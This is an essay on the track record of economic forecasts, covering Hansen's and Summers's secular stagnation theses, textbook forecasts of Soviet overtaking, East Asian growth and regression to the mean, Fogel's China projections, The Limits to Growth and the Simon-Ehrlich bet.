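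Alvin Hansen's main evidence was that the recovery from the Great Depression was weak and ended in 1937, before the United States reached full employment. He described secular stagnation as "sick recoveries which die in their infancy", followed by depressions that feed on themselves. But he did not forecast an end to growth. With a stationary population, he wrote, income per person could rise as fast as before on half the investment. He feared that the other half of the country's usual saving would not be invested.

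### The replies

*Secular Stagnation* (Backhouse and Boianovsky 2015), a history of the idea, describes two arguments that investment outlets could never run out, both from economists at the University of Chicago. Frank Knight counted every productive resource as capital, so no resource was fixed and returns need not fall as capital accumulated. Henry Simons argued that low interest rates make long-lasting assets much more attractive. A building that earns $100 a year forever is worth $2,000 to an investor who requires a return of 5 percent, and $10,000 to one who requires 1 percent. A small fall in interest rates could therefore prompt a lot of construction. Simons's argument is weaker if investors want extra return for risk, because the return they require can stay well above zero even when the central bank's rate is zero.

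The Cambridge economist A. C. Pigou argued that when prices and wages fall in a depression, people feel richer and save less because the money they already hold buys more. In principle, prices keep falling until saving matches investment at full employment. Hansen replied that the effect depended on who ended up with the extra wealth. Don Patinkin, who later worked out Pigou's argument in detail, thought it ruled out permanent stagnation but not a long spell of unemployment. Since falling prices also make debts harder to repay, Pigou's mechanism seems a poor reason to dismiss a forecast about the next ten or twenty years.

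A more practical objection was that slow population growth changes saving as well as investment. George Terborgh, who wrote a book-length attack on Hansen for the machinery makers' trade association in 1945, argued that an ageing population saves less. Decades later Paul Samuelson, a former colleague of Hansen's, reached a similar conclusion with a formal model. Theory alone can't determine whether saving or investment falls further, but if both fall, slow population growth need not leave a gap between them, and the arithmetic that worried Keynes is incomplete.

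### The slump that did not come

The end of the Second World War looked like an ideal test of the stagnation forecast. More than 11 million people were leaving the armed forces, and defence plants were letting go of some 9 million or more workers. *Reconsidering Expectations of Economic Growth After World War II* (Fogel 2005) puts the total at about 21 million, in a job market of about 60 million.

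Samuelson and Everett Hagen warned in 1943 that depressions would become more common. They argued that greater wealth had raised saving, while the frontier and population growth no longer supported investment. By the autumn of 1945, well-publicised forecasts predicted that eight million Americans would be unemployed by late 1946 and that national output would fall by more than $20 billion. Unemployment in 1946 averaged about 2.3 million. Samuelson admitted anonymously that year that experts were just starting to "crawl out of the forecasters' doghouse".

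The recession of 1945 lasted eight months, and a 37-month expansion followed. An 11-month recession began at the end of the decade and was followed by 45 months of growth. By 1953 unemployment was below 3 percent, and civilian employment was 15 percent higher than at its wartime peak.

Hansen had not forecast this slump. In 1943 he wrote that consumers and firms had put off so much spending that a genuine and fairly long postwar boom was possible, and according to O'Rourke he worried about inflation. Economists who applied his theory to 1946 made worse forecasts than Hansen, who knew that it applied over decades and that special circumstances could override it for years.

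Hansen's longer-run assumptions were also wrong. He expected the US population to grow a third as much in the 1940s as it had in the 1920s, or by about 5 million, but the 1950 census counted about 19 million more people than the 1940 census. His population forecast was the most confident part of the address and relied on the best demographic forecasts of his day, but the baby boom that began after the war proved it wrong. O'Rourke finds that in Britain, where population growth rose only a little, the pessimists were wrong because technical progress sped up.

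Hansen also misjudged the 1930s. On the Conversable Economist blog, the economics editor Timothy Taylor cites the historian Alexander Field's finding that the United States produced at least a third more in 1941 than in 1929 with about the same number of workers and amount of capital. That is a remarkable rise in productivity for a period that included the Depression. Taylor also blames the recession of 1937–38 on the Federal Reserve, which tightened policy out of a needless fear of inflation. If he is right, a policy mistake largely explains why Hansen's main example of a short-lived recovery ended early.

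Rapid technical progress does not by itself refute Hansen, however. Alan Sweezy, an economist in his circle, pointed out in 1943 that stagnation meant idle workers and factories, which could exist alongside fast-improving technology. Economists also kept writing about stagnation after the slump forecasts had passed. Fogel counted 59 academic articles on secular stagnation from the 1950s, almost as many as the 65 from the 1940s. Unemployment at the peak of each boom rose from 2.5 percent in the early 1950s to 4 percent in 1957 and 5 percent in 1960. Samuelson called this sluggishness rather than stagnation in his textbook. The rate then fell to 3.5 percent in 1969.

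### Did big government prove Hansen right?

Hansen never accepted that the boom had refuted him. In the 1950s he called the previous fifteen years a "laboratory experiment" in what American business could do when demand was adequate. He credited the government's much larger budget with supplying that demand, and he believed the country had avoided stagnation by doing what he had recommended.

Hansen's forecast was already conditional on government spending before the war. He told the committee in May 1939 that the country could overcome chronic unemployment only by adding public investment "on a considerable scale" to private investment. O'Rourke describes the theory as "as much a policy prescription as a prediction", and Fogel, who thinks that postwar forecasts were generally too pessimistic, agrees that the dispute was about whether full employment required high government spending. To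 score the forecast properly, we would need to know how the postwar United States would have performed with a small government.

The closest thing to that is 1947 and 1948. The federal government had cut its spending to about 12 percent of GDP, little more than before the war, and was running a budget surplus, yet unemployment was just under 4 percent. This weakens Hansen's defence but does not refute it, because he had forecast that pent-up demand would produce a boom in those years. By the time that demand had faded, the Korean War had pushed federal spending to about a fifth of GDP, and it never returned to its prewar share.

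If private investment had been too weak to use the nation's saving, the government might have had to borrow ever more. Samuelson's textbook illustrated secular stagnation with a rising public debt. Instead, federal debt fell from more than 100% of GDP in 1946 to about 25% in the mid-1970s, so the postwar economy did not need permanent large deficits. It may still have needed a large government, because public spending can support demand even when taxes pay for it. If the government taxes households $100 and spends it all, total demand rises, because households would have saved some of that money.

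Hansen's forecast of what his remedy would do is easier to score. In 1938 he wanted the government to spend heavily if national income fell towards $60 billion and to taper off its spending as income approached $70 billion. Full employment would have required about $80 billion. Beyond $70 billion, he believed, unions and firms would push up wages and prices, and more public spending would do little for real output. He therefore expected the economy to fall short of full employment even if the government took his advice. After the war, government was much larger, so his condition was met, and the economy did much better than he had said it could, with very low unemployment and, for most of the 1950s and 1960s, moderate inflation.

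O'Rourke tests Hansen's mechanism. For successive periods since the eighteenth century, he adds population growth to the rate of technical progress and compares the total with unemployment. If Hansen was right, unemployment should have been lower in periods when the total was higher. It was in Britain, where the correlation is −0.8. The American correlation is −0.78, but only if he leaves out the Great Depression, when technology was improving fast and unemployment was very high. He has only a few periods for each country, causation could run in either direction, and he declines to base any claim on this evidence. Oddly, Hansen's theory fits the United States badly in the decade that inspired it. It fits interwar Britain better, since both population growth and technical progress were weak there.

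Hansen's forecast was conditional on government spending, so it was not simply wrong, but it was not a success either. His population forecast failed badly, the inventions of the 1930s were more important than he realised, and the one short period of small government after the war was prosperous. His idea that a modern economy can get stuck with too little demand for years remains plausible and was worth knowing, but it did not predict how the next thirty years would go.

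### Summers revives the idea

Summers raised the subject on 8 November 2013, in a speech at the International Monetary Fund that the fund's journal later published as *Have We Entered An Age Of Secular Stagnation?* (2015). He had argued the other side in a debate in November 2011. Equitable Growth's *Ashok Rao on the Intellectual Evolution of Larry Summers* records that he accepted that the United States was short of demand but said its problems were much smaller than Japan's.

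Summers began his 2013 case with the years before the crisis. Americans had borrowed enormous sums and house prices had soared, which should have overheated the economy and raised inflation. According to The Fiscal Times' *Larry Summers on Why Our Economy Needs More Bubbles* (2013), he argued that growth and the job market had been only decent even then. He inferred that underlying demand must already have been weak.

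The second piece of evidence was the weak recovery. Officials had contained the financial panic by November 2009, but four years later the share of Americans with jobs had hardly risen, and GDP was falling further behind earlier projections. Quartz's *Larry Summers just confirmed that the world still has to pay attention* also reports Summers's comparison with Japan, whose economy in 2013 was half as large as economists in the 1990s had predicted.

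Summers asked the audience to suppose that the real interest rate needed for full employment had fallen to minus 2 or minus 3 percent in the middle of the 2000s. With inflation near 2 percent, a central bank might then be unable to restore full employment by ordinary means. It could get close only by keeping interest rates so low that people bid up houses and shares, which would bring the next crash nearer. Hansen had not argued this way because he thought interest rates had little effect on investment. Pigou first restated Hansen's theory in terms of a negative natural rate of interest, to criticise it, and Lawrence Klein made that rate a central part of Keynesian economics in 1947.

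In later papers Summers named several causes. Population growth was slowing, as Hansen had said. The leading industries, such as software, needed less capital than steel or cars, and capital goods such as computers were getting cheaper, so a firm could buy the same equipment with less borrowing. Greater inequality also raised saving, because the rich save more of their income.

Summers's forecast differs from Robert Gordon's, which is that useful innovation is slowing down. Gordon's theory concerns how much an economy could produce if everyone who wanted work had it, while Summers asked why it produced less than that. A shortage of demand brings unemployment, low inflation and low interest rates, whereas slow innovation can hold back growth even at full employment. The two problems can also reinforce each other. Slower innovation gives firms less reason to invest, which weakens demand, and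 long unemployment can erode workers' skills, which reduces what the economy can produce.

Other economists agreed with Summers about the symptoms but thought they would pass. Kenneth Rogoff of Harvard attributed the slow recovery to a "debt supercycle", in which households and governments spend years working off the debts of a boom before normal growth returns. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, blamed excess saving from abroad and noted that a country with too much saving can lend it to other countries. In *Rethinking Secular Stagnation After Seventeen Months* (2015), Summers said that both views overlapped heavily with his own, which he still preferred.

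Bernanke's point has some historical support. O'Rourke estimates that British interest rates would have averaged 1.2 percentage points lower between 1870 and 1913 if Britain had not sent so much capital abroad. But in the same British figures, unemployment was higher when more capital was leaving the country. Lending abroad can absorb a country's savings without creating jobs at home, at least under the fixed exchange rates of that time.

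### From low inflation to 9 percent

Summers gave no growth rate or date in his speech. In February 2015, in *Reflections on Secular Stagnation*, he called the problem the great economic challenge of "the next 20 years in the industrial world", a period that ends in 2035 and is now more than half over.

The 2013 forecast was fairly accurate through 2019. The Federal Reserve kept its policy rate near zero until December 2015 and never raised it above 2.5 percent before the pandemic, and inflation stayed mostly below the Fed's 2 percent target. Real GDP per person grew at a little under 2 percent a year, close to the long-run average. Unemployment was the exception, falling from about 7 percent in late 2013 to 3.5 percent in late 2019.

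At that point the real policy rate was about zero. If the natural rate had been minus 2 or minus 3 percent, a real rate of zero should have kept unemployment high. Summers appears to have put the natural rate at least two points too low. He could reply that the federal government ran a deficit of more than 4 percent of GDP in 2019, unusually large for a year of full employment, and that the deficit made up for weak private investment. Hansen's defence was the same, and the data cannot rule it out in either case.

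Summers had nonetheless been right about the direction of interest rates when the officials who set them were wrong. Federal Reserve policymakers regularly publish where they expect their policy rate to settle in the long run. Subtracting their 2 percent inflation target gives a real rate, which the table compares with other estimates.

| Estimate of the long-run real interest rate | Percent |
|---|---|
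| Summers, 2013 | −2 to −3 |
| Federal Reserve policymakers (median), December 2013 | 2.0 |
| Federal Reserve policymakers (median), December 2019 | 0.5 |
| Federal Reserve policymakers (median), December 2025 | 1.0 |
| Professional forecasters, 2023 | 1.0 |
| Professional forecasters, early 2026 | 1.7 |

Federal Reserve policymakers cut their estimate of the long-run interest rate by 1.5 points in six years. An investor who trusted Summers in 2013 would have done better than one who trusted the Fed's estimate.

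The pandemic then provided a rough test of secular stagnation. The United States borrowed several trillion dollars to support households and firms, including a $1.9 trillion package in March 2021. Summers warned that the package was far larger than the economy needed and could set off the worst inflation in a generation. Consumer prices rose 9.1 percent in the year to June 2022, the largest increase in about forty years. The Federal Reserve raised its interest rate from near zero to more than 5 percent by July 2023.

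Excess demand and 9 percent inflation are the opposite of secular stagnation, but they are consistent with the theory, because according to it governments could always end a shortage of demand by spending enough. The episode showed that they could even spend too much. Summers's warning was consistent with his earlier view, since he thought the new spending was much larger than the gap in demand. Wars and shortages also pushed up prices in those years, so the inflation rate is not an exact measure of excess demand.

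The economy's performance in 2023 was harder to reconcile with Summers's 2013 suggestion that the natural real interest rate was far below zero. The real policy rate reached roughly 2 percent that year, four or five points above the natural rate he had suggested, yet the economy grew by almost 3 percent and unemployment stayed below 4 percent. High rates take time to work, and many households had fixed their mortgages at low rates, but a policy rate so far above the natural rate should still have caused a severe recession.

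Summers changed his mind, and in a public debate in March 2023 he argued that real rates would probably not fall back to their pre-pandemic level, largely because governments were borrowing much more. His opponent, Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, thought that the forces that had lowered rates for decades were still at work and would bring them down again once inflation was under control. Blanchard had argued in his 2019 presidential address to the American Economic Association that public debt costs little when interest rates stay below the growth rate. He became more cautious as bond yields rose, and by November 2023 he was writing about what governments should do if markets were right to expect higher real rates for a long time.

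Professional forecasters have since moved towards Summers's newer view. Kishor, in *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?*, studies a survey that asks them to forecast the average ten-year bond yield and average inflation over the next decade. The difference between the two forecasts, an implied real rate, rose from about 1.0 percent in 2023 to 1.7 percent in early 2026. Expected inflation hardly contributed, since the ten-year forecast reached only 2.5 percent during the 2022 surge and is now 2.3 percent. The forecasters treated the surge as temporary but came to expect a lasting rise in real rates.

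The 1.7 percent probably overstates the natural rate, the short-term rate a central bank would need, because investors usually want some extra return for tying up their money for ten years. That may be part of why it is higher than the Federal Reserve's 1.0 percent.

Kishor connects the rise to productivity. Over the same period the forecasters raised their estimate of ten-year productivity growth from 1.3 to 1.8 percent, and faster productivity growth should make investment more profitable and so raise the natural rate. But before 2010 their productivity and real-rate forecasts tended to move in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.54. The correlation has been 0.61 since 2011, and Kishor attributes part of the change to the debate over secular stagnation. The fact that both forecasts rose is therefore weak evidence that one caused the other.

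What higher real rates imply for the stagnation forecast depends on why they have risen. If firms now have better uses for capital, the shortage that worried Hansen and Summers has eased. The building of data centres for AI looks very like the great new industry that Hansen could not find in the 1930s. If the cause is government borrowing, which has been running at about 6 percent of GDP in the United States, the shortage may still be there and public deficits may be filling it. Only a large cut in those deficits would show which explanation is true, and the United States has not tried one.

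## Postwar forecasts about the Soviet Union, Asia and resource limits

Many economists expected a slump after the Second World War, one of several predicted disasters that did not happen. In 2004 Fogel, a Nobel-winning economic historian at the University of Chicago, reviewed forecasts from the decades after 1945 and called them "uniformly too pessimistic". The American economy did not stagnate, much of Asia grew rich, and food production outpaced population.

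Calling economists' forecasts uniformly pessimistic goes too far, because Fogel's own lecture describes guesses that were far too optimistic. He recalled that in the 1960s and 1970s people played a game of guessing when Soviet income per person would overtake American income, and that in the 1980s they played it again with Japan.

### When the Soviet Union would overtake the United States

The best-known forecast about the Soviet economy appeared in Paul Samuelson's *Economics*, a textbook used by millions of students. According to Cafe Hayek's *Growing Fast and Getting Nowhere* (2006), the 1961 edition had a graph of American and Soviet output from 1960 to 2000, with American output starting at twice the Soviet level. Samuelson gave a range of growth rates for each country, but even the lowest Soviet rate was above the highest American one, so he projected that Soviet output would overtake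 American output between 1984 and 1997.

To meet those dates, Soviet output had to grow 1.9 to 2.9 percentage points a year faster than American output, which would have brought it to 60 to 67 percent of the American level by 1970. But the graph in the 1970 edition again showed Soviet output starting at half the American level and growing much faster. Marginal Revolution's *Soviet Growth & American Textbooks* (2010) gives the dates in the 1980 edition.

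| Edition | Forecast date of overtaking | Years after the edition |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 1984 to 1997 | 23 to 36 |
| 1970 | 2005 at the latest | up to 35 |
| 1980 | 2002 to 2012 | 22 to 32 |

Between 1961 and 1980, the earliest forecast date for Soviet output to overtake America's moved back by 18 years. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991. On one estimate, its output in 1990 was about 45 percent of America's, whereas the growth rates in the 1961 forecast implied 88 to 119 percent.

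Campbell McConnell, in a rival bestselling textbook, also put Soviet output at half the American level in 1963 and reported that it was growing two to three times as fast. If American output had grown 3.5 percent a year and Soviet output twice as fast, the Soviet economy would have been about 20 percent larger than the American one by 1990. McConnell's 1990 edition still put Soviet output at half the American level.

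### How the textbooks went wrong

The Soviet economy grew fast in the 1950s, but for reasons that could not last. It was rebuilding after the war, moving farm workers into factories and investing a very large share of its income. Samuelson and McConnell explained the growth with the production possibilities frontier, a curve that shows the most an economy can make of one good for each amount of another. They assumed that the Soviet economy wasted nothing and so was on the curve. On that assumption, the main difference between the Soviet Union and the United States was that the Soviets chose to consume less and invest more, and so would grow faster.

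The economist Brad DeLong has defended these forecasts as a reasonable use of the standard growth model, in a passage that Bet On It's *The Solow Model and Soviet Growth Optimism* quotes and disputes. The model does justify forecasting some catching up. But each extra machine adds less output than the one before, and all machines wear out, so a higher investment rate raises growth only for a time. In the long run:

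output per worker is proportional to (investment share of income)^(α / (1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income. If it is a third, the exponent is one half, and doubling the investment share raises output per worker by 41 percent. If Soviet output would have settled at half the American level with both countries investing the same share of income, doubling the Soviet share would have raised it to 71 percent of the American level. Matching the American level would have required four times the American investment share. The Soviet Union could plausibly have overtaken the United States only if capital's share were closer to a half, which is well above the American figure.

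The data were doubtful too. Official Soviet statistics greatly exaggerated growth. In 1987 the journalist Vasily Selyunin and the economist Grigory Khanin estimated that Soviet national income had risen six- or sevenfold since 1928, against an official figure of more than eightyfold. Western estimates, including those of the CIA, were much more careful, but goods without market prices were hard to value, and a planned economy could produce many goods that nobody wanted.

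Bad data cannot be the whole explanation, because the textbooks contradicted themselves. Levy and Peart (2011), in *Soviet growth and American textbooks*, found that from 1960 to 1980 the textbooks reported faster growth in the Soviet Union than in the United States but kept the ratio of Soviet to US output constant, even though faster Soviet growth would have raised it. Readers could have found the mistake by comparing two editions. The textbooks also played down the uncertainty of the estimates, and Samuelson offered little explanation for the postponed dates beyond remarks about bad weather. His 1989 edition still cited the Soviet Union as proof that "a socialist command economy can function and even thrive".

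Economists disagree about why the error lasted so long. Levy and Peart blame simple models that left out institutions. If left-wing sympathy had been the cause, they argue, the more left-wing textbooks of Lorie Tarshis and Robert Heilbroner should have made the error most. Instead, those two books were more tentative and avoided it. Bryan Caplan, in Bet On It's *Why Were American Econ Textbooks So Pro-Soviet?*, still suspects ideology and would like the comparison to include firmly right-wing economists. A handful of textbooks cannot settle the question, and the evidence for overconfidence is much stronger than the evidence for any particular cause.

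### Japan

Japan was a better candidate for overtaking because its growth was real and its statistics were sound. Its income per person rose tenfold in four decades, a rise that Fogel says took the leaders of the Industrial Revolution about 150 years. By the late 1980s many people credited this growth to industrial policy and close ties among firms, and expected Japan to keep outcompeting everyone else.

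Japan's fastest growth had already ended by about 1970. Income per person grew 9 percent a year from 1959 to 1970 and 3.4 percent in the period that followed, and it hardly grew for years after the crash of the early 1990s. Adjusted for prices, Japanese output per person was more than four-fifths of the American level around 1990 and is now about three-fifths. Within a decade of the boom, many of the same features of the Japanese system had become the standard explanation for its failure.

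### The growth that few economists expected

People guessing when the Soviet Union would win missed the growth in East Asia. Fogel says economists could see that incomes there were rising, but a common opinion into the 1970s was that this was a fluke. The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal was also pessimistic about India, arguing in his three-volume *Asian Drama* (1968) that it would struggle to sustain high growth because its culture valued asceticism over getting richer.

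Fogel compared such views with how much each economy had grown by the end of the century. The growth rates below are calculated from his multiples.

| Economy | GDP in 1999 as a multiple of 1950 | Growth (percent a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 46.8 | 8.2 |
| South Korea | 38.9 | 7.8 |
| China | 25.6 | 6.8 |
| Japan | 16.1 | 5.8 |
| Indonesia | 9.5 | 4.7 |
| India | 8.1 | 4.4 |
| United States | 5.1 | 3.4 |
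| Five large western European countries | 5.0 | 3.3 |

The pessimists were wrong about South Korea and Taiwan. India is a different case because these figures are for total GDP and its population nearly tripled. Its income per person grew 2.09 percent a year from 1950 to 1993, slightly below the world average of 2.15 percent (Pritchett and Summers 2014, *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*). Myrdal's forecast therefore held for 25 years, but growth then rose to 4.2 percent a year from 1993 to 2002 and 6.3 percent from 2002 to 2010.

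Myrdal's explanation was weaker than his forecast, because a centuries-old culture cannot easily account for growth that tripled within two decades. Many economists credit the market reforms of the early 1990s for the acceleration, though others date it to the early 1980s.

### Fast growth usually fades

Lant Pritchett, a development economist at Harvard, and Lawrence Summers, who had revived the idea of secular stagnation a year earlier, argue more generally that countries' growth rates persist little over time. If culture, climate or institutions set a country's growth rate, growth should persist, because those things change slowly. But among 142 countries, the correlation between growth in the 1990s and growth in the 2000s was only 0.24, and between the 1970s and the 2000s it was about zero.

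They tested how much of a country's advantage carries over from one decade to the next. An extrapolator assumes that all of it does. In the data about 0.3 of it did, and less over longer gaps, which gives a simple rule:

expected growth = world average + 0.3 × (past growth − world average)

If the world average is 2 percent, a country that has grown 8 percent a year should grow about 3.8 percent a year over the next decade. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it happens whenever an unusually good result is partly due to temporary causes. Past growth explained at most 13 percent of the differences in growth in the following decade, so forecasts made this way are very imprecise.

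Very fast growth tends to end abruptly. Pritchett and Summers list 28 periods in which income per person grew by more than 6 percent a year. The median length was nine years, although their method could not detect periods shorter than eight. Of the 21 periods that had ended, 19 ended in a slowdown and two in even faster growth. Median growth afterwards was 2.1 percent a year. Brazil grew 5.2 percent a year from 1967 to 1980 and then almost not at all for 22 years, which nobody predicted in 1980.

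This also explains why projecting past growth works so well for rich countries. Pritchett and Summers took Danish income during the First World War and extended it 94 years at its earlier growth rate of 1.9 percent. This gave $23,212 for 2010, close to the actual figure of $23,513. Denmark had been growing at close to the world's long-run average, so extrapolation and regression to the mean gave nearly the same answer. The two methods differ most for countries with spectacular recent growth, which are the ones that attract bold forecasts.

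In 2014, China and India had spectacular growth records. Pritchett and Summers published the growth rates their regressions implied for the two countries from 2013 to 2023, alongside a scenario in which the growth of the 2000s continued. Both projections can now be compared with official figures.

| Growth of income per person, 2013–2023 (percent a year) | China | India |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation of 2000–2010 growth | 9.7 | 6.0 |
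| Regression to the mean, allowing for initial income | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| Actual, approximately | 5.7 | 4.8 |

Regression to the mean was more accurate than extrapolating past growth both times, though it was somewhat too pessimistic. Its forecast of China's income in 2023 was less than 10 percent too low, whereas extrapolation would have been more than 40 percent too high. However, few forecasters expected China to keep growing by nearly 10 percent a year. In 2013 the International Monetary Fund forecast growth of 6.5 percent a year for 2014 to 2018, which was closer to the actual rate of about 6.4 percent than regression to the mean was.

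The rule would also have missed the most important success stories. Around 1970, it would have predicted growth of 3 to 4 percent a year for South Korea. Korea grew by more than 6 percent a year until 1982 and by 8.4 percent a year for the next nine years. Taiwan grew by 6.8 percent a year for 32 years. Pritchett and Summers found that booms last longer than slumps. On average, about 44 percent of above-average growth carried over to the next decade, compared with 7 percent of below-average growth. Forecasts that a boom will fade are right more often than not, but the exceptions changed many people's lives.

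### Fogel's forecasts for China

Economists' mistaken forecasts about Asia made Fogel very optimistic about China. Around 2000 he told an audience at Peking University that by 2025 China would buy 45 million cars a year, as many as the whole world was then buying. He based this on the relationship between income and car purchases in the United States from 1910 to 1970, and assumed that Chinese GDP would grow by about 6 percent a year. His Chinese friends thought he was a little overenthusiastic, but by 2004 he suspected that he had been too pessimistic.

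China bought 24.1 million passenger cars in 2025, or 27.3 million vehicles including lorries and buses, according to Gasgoo's *China's 2025 auto market hits new highs in both annual sales, output*. The more familiar total of 34.4 million includes exports. Fogel's forecast was 65 to 87 percent too high, but he was right that the market would become enormous. China had made only 4.4 million vehicles in 2003.

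Chinese GDP grew about 8 percent a year from 2000 to 2025, faster than he assumed, so the mistake must lie in the link between income and cars. Zhou (2026), in *Why Is China's Domestic Auto Market Declining So Sharply in 2026?*, points out that crowded cities, scarce parking and good public transport limit how many cars a country can use. China now has about 260 vehicles per 1,000 people. Many families already own a car that works well enough, so carmakers depend more on replacement sales, which people can put off.

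The gap is also widening. Sales inside China fell 22.4 percent in the first nine months of 2026, after government incentives had brought some purchases forward into 2025. Passenger-car sales fell in October for the fourteenth month in a row, according to Morningstar's *China Passenger-Car Sales Slump in October Despite Export Boom* (2026).

Fogel's GDP forecast did much better. He predicted that by 2030 China and Southeast Asia, in which he included South Korea, Taiwan and Hong Kong, would together produce more than the United States and the five largest European economies combined. By the International Monetary Fund's estimates for 2026, adjusted for price differences between countries, the Asian group produces about $61 trillion and the Western group about $56 trillion, so the forecast has come true four years early. At market exchange rates the Asian group still produces less than the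 United States alone, but Fogel's lecture used price-adjusted figures. He also expected American income per person to remain several times China's, and it is about three times as high.

*Capitalism & democracy in 2040* (Fogel 2007) forecast that China's economy would reach $123.7 trillion in 2040, in 2000 prices. That would be 40 percent of world output and nearly three times what the whole world produced in 2000. The forecast required growth of 8.4 percent a year for forty years. China came close to that rate for the first 25, but growth has slowed to about 5 percent, and reaching the forecast would now take about 9 percent a year until 2040. If China grows 4.5 percent a year instead, the forecast will be about 1.9 times its actual output in 2040.

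Fogel's reasons should have made him more cautious. He expected 3 percentage points of growth a year from people leaving farms for factories and offices, but that growth shrinks as fewer farm workers remain. He expected more than 6 points from education, if every young person finished high school and half went to college. But he estimated that a college graduate was 3 times as productive as someone with less than a ninth-grade education, and a high-school graduate 1.8 times. Even if every Chinese worker had started with less than a ninth-grade education, the average worker would have become 2.4 times as productive (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1.8), which is 3 percent growth a year over thirty years.

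### The Limits to Growth

The most famous postwar warning about resources, *The Limits to Growth* (1972), came from a team of non-economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led by Dennis Meadows, with Donella Meadows as lead author. The Club of Rome, an international group of businesspeople, scientists and officials, commissioned it. The team built a computer model called World3, which linked population, industry, food, pollution and non-renewable resources, and ran it to 2100.

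The "standard run" in *The Limits to Growth* (1972) assumes no major change in how people behave. Industry grows until resources become hard to extract. Mines and wells then take more and more capital, which leaves less to replace worn-out factories, and industrial output collapses. Farming, which relies on industry for fertiliser and machinery, collapses too. Population keeps rising for some years, because so many people are young, and then falls as death rates climb. If the stock of resources is doubled, pollution causes the collapse instead. Only runs with deliberate limits on population and industrial capital, together with better technology, settle into a steady state.

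Readers often remember the book for predicting that the world would run out of oil and copper before 2000. It did contain a table of dates, but these were illustrations of how compound growth eats up a fixed stock. If a stock would last S years at today's rate of use, and use grows at a rate r, it lasts:

T = ln(1 + r × S) / r

In *The Limits to Growth* (1972), known copper reserves would last 36 years at the 1970 rate of use, 21 years if use grew 4.6 percent a year, and 48 years if use grew at that rate but reserves were five times as large. The arithmetic is correct, but reserves include only the deposits that companies have found and can mine at a profit, and companies keep looking for more. After half a century of mining, the world's copper reserves are about three times as large as the book's figure.

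William Nordhaus of Yale, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on the economics of climate change, wrote the best-known economic critique in 1973. He examined World2, the earlier model by Jay Forrester on which World3 was based. Nordhaus objected that Forrester had not estimated the model's relationships from data, and that the way population responded to income looked wrong. The model also left out continuing technical progress and the role of prices, which encourage people to use less of a scarce material and find substitutes. When Nordhaus changed those assumptions, the results changed drastically. Forrester and two colleagues replied that he had misread the population equations, because he had compared a relationship that held everything else constant with raw figures in which everything varied.

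World3 started with enough resources for 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. If use grows 4 percent a year, they last 60 years. If industry learns to economise and use grows by only 1 percent a year, they last 125 years. If use falls by half a percent a year, they never run out, because all future use adds up to only 200 years' worth at the 1970 rate. Avoiding depletion therefore depends on technical progress cutting the materials used per unit of output faster than output grows. Pollution per unit of output must also fall faster than output grows if total pollution is to decline, but this is harder to achieve because polluters don't have to pay for most of the pollution unless governments intervene.

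In a second critique, in 1992, Nordhaus estimated that scarce resources and environmental damage would reduce annual growth by between a quarter and a third of a percentage point until the middle of this century. That is far less severe than collapse, but over 60 years it would leave incomes about 15 percent lower than they would otherwise be.

Fears about food supply and population growth look less justified in hindsight. In Fogel's figures, food supply per person rose 24 percent worldwide and 73 percent in China between 1961 and 2000, while the world's population doubled. Demographers had long expected birth rates in poor countries to fall about twenty years after death rates did. By 1973 this had not happened, and leading demographers began to give up on the theory just as birth rates started to fall. Between 1970 and 2003, the average number of children per woman fell from 4.8 to 1.7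 in China and from 5.1 to 2.6 in Indonesia.

### The bet on five metals

The economist Julian Simon thought people would always find ways around scarcity, and in 1980 he offered to bet that raw materials would get cheaper. Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who had warned in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve, accepted with two colleagues. They chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and bought $200 worth of each on paper. If the inflation-adjusted price of the $1,000 basket rose by 1990, Simon would pay them the difference, and if it fell, they would pay him.

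World population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, but the real price of the basket of metals fell by more than half, so Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

The bet was a fair test of both sides' claims, and Ehrlich's group had picked the metals. But it covered only ten years, and conditions in that decade favored Simon. Prices in 1980 were high after the commodity boom of the 1970s, a deep recession followed, and an international agreement that had propped up the price of tin collapsed in 1985. Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski reran the bet in 2010 for the ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won most of them. Metal prices also don't reflect the loss of species or a warmer climate, which were among Ehrlich's main concerns.

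### Checking the 1972 model against later data

Several researchers have compared World3 with real-world data. Graham Turner found in 2008 that thirty years of data followed the standard run well, and he repeated the comparison in 2014. In 2021 Gaya Herrington found that data up to about 2019 were closest to two other runs, one with twice the resources and one with much faster technical progress. In both, growth stops within roughly a decade or two. In 2023 Arjuna Nebel and colleagues refitted the model's parameters to recent data and still got a collapse, with slightly later and higher peaks.

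These comparisons are weaker evidence than they sound. Population, food and industry rise until about 2020 in nearly all the runs, so it is hard to distinguish the runs using data from a period of growth. Extending the trends of 1970 would have matched much of the same data without any theory of collapse. Refitting the model does not test the theory either, because World3's structure makes growth end once resources become scarce or pollution builds up, and the new parameters mostly change when it ends.

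By Turner's account, the standard run, which *The Limits to Growth* treated as its baseline, has industrial output per person falling steeply from about 2015. World manufacturing output per person instead rose by more than a tenth between 2015 and 2023, despite the pandemic, so the standard run has failed on timing. The runs with more resources or better technology have industry peaking over the next couple of decades, so they have not failed yet and will be much easier to judge by 2040.

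## The 1990s productivity revival that forecasters missed

US productivity growth slowed sharply in 1973, the year after *The Limits to Growth* came out, and stayed slow long after the decade's oil shortages ended. Output per hour in private business outside farming grew 2.8 percent a year from 1947 to 1973. According to the figures economists had in 1997, it had grown only about 1.1 percent a year since then.

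Forecasters were slow to accept the productivity slowdown of the 1970s. In 1970 the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the American president, forecast long-run productivity growth of 2.8 percent. Its later forecasts, collected in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004), fell to 2.4 percent in 1974, 2.1 percent in 1977 and 1.5 percent in 1979. The 1979 forecast was about right, but it came six years after the slowdown began.

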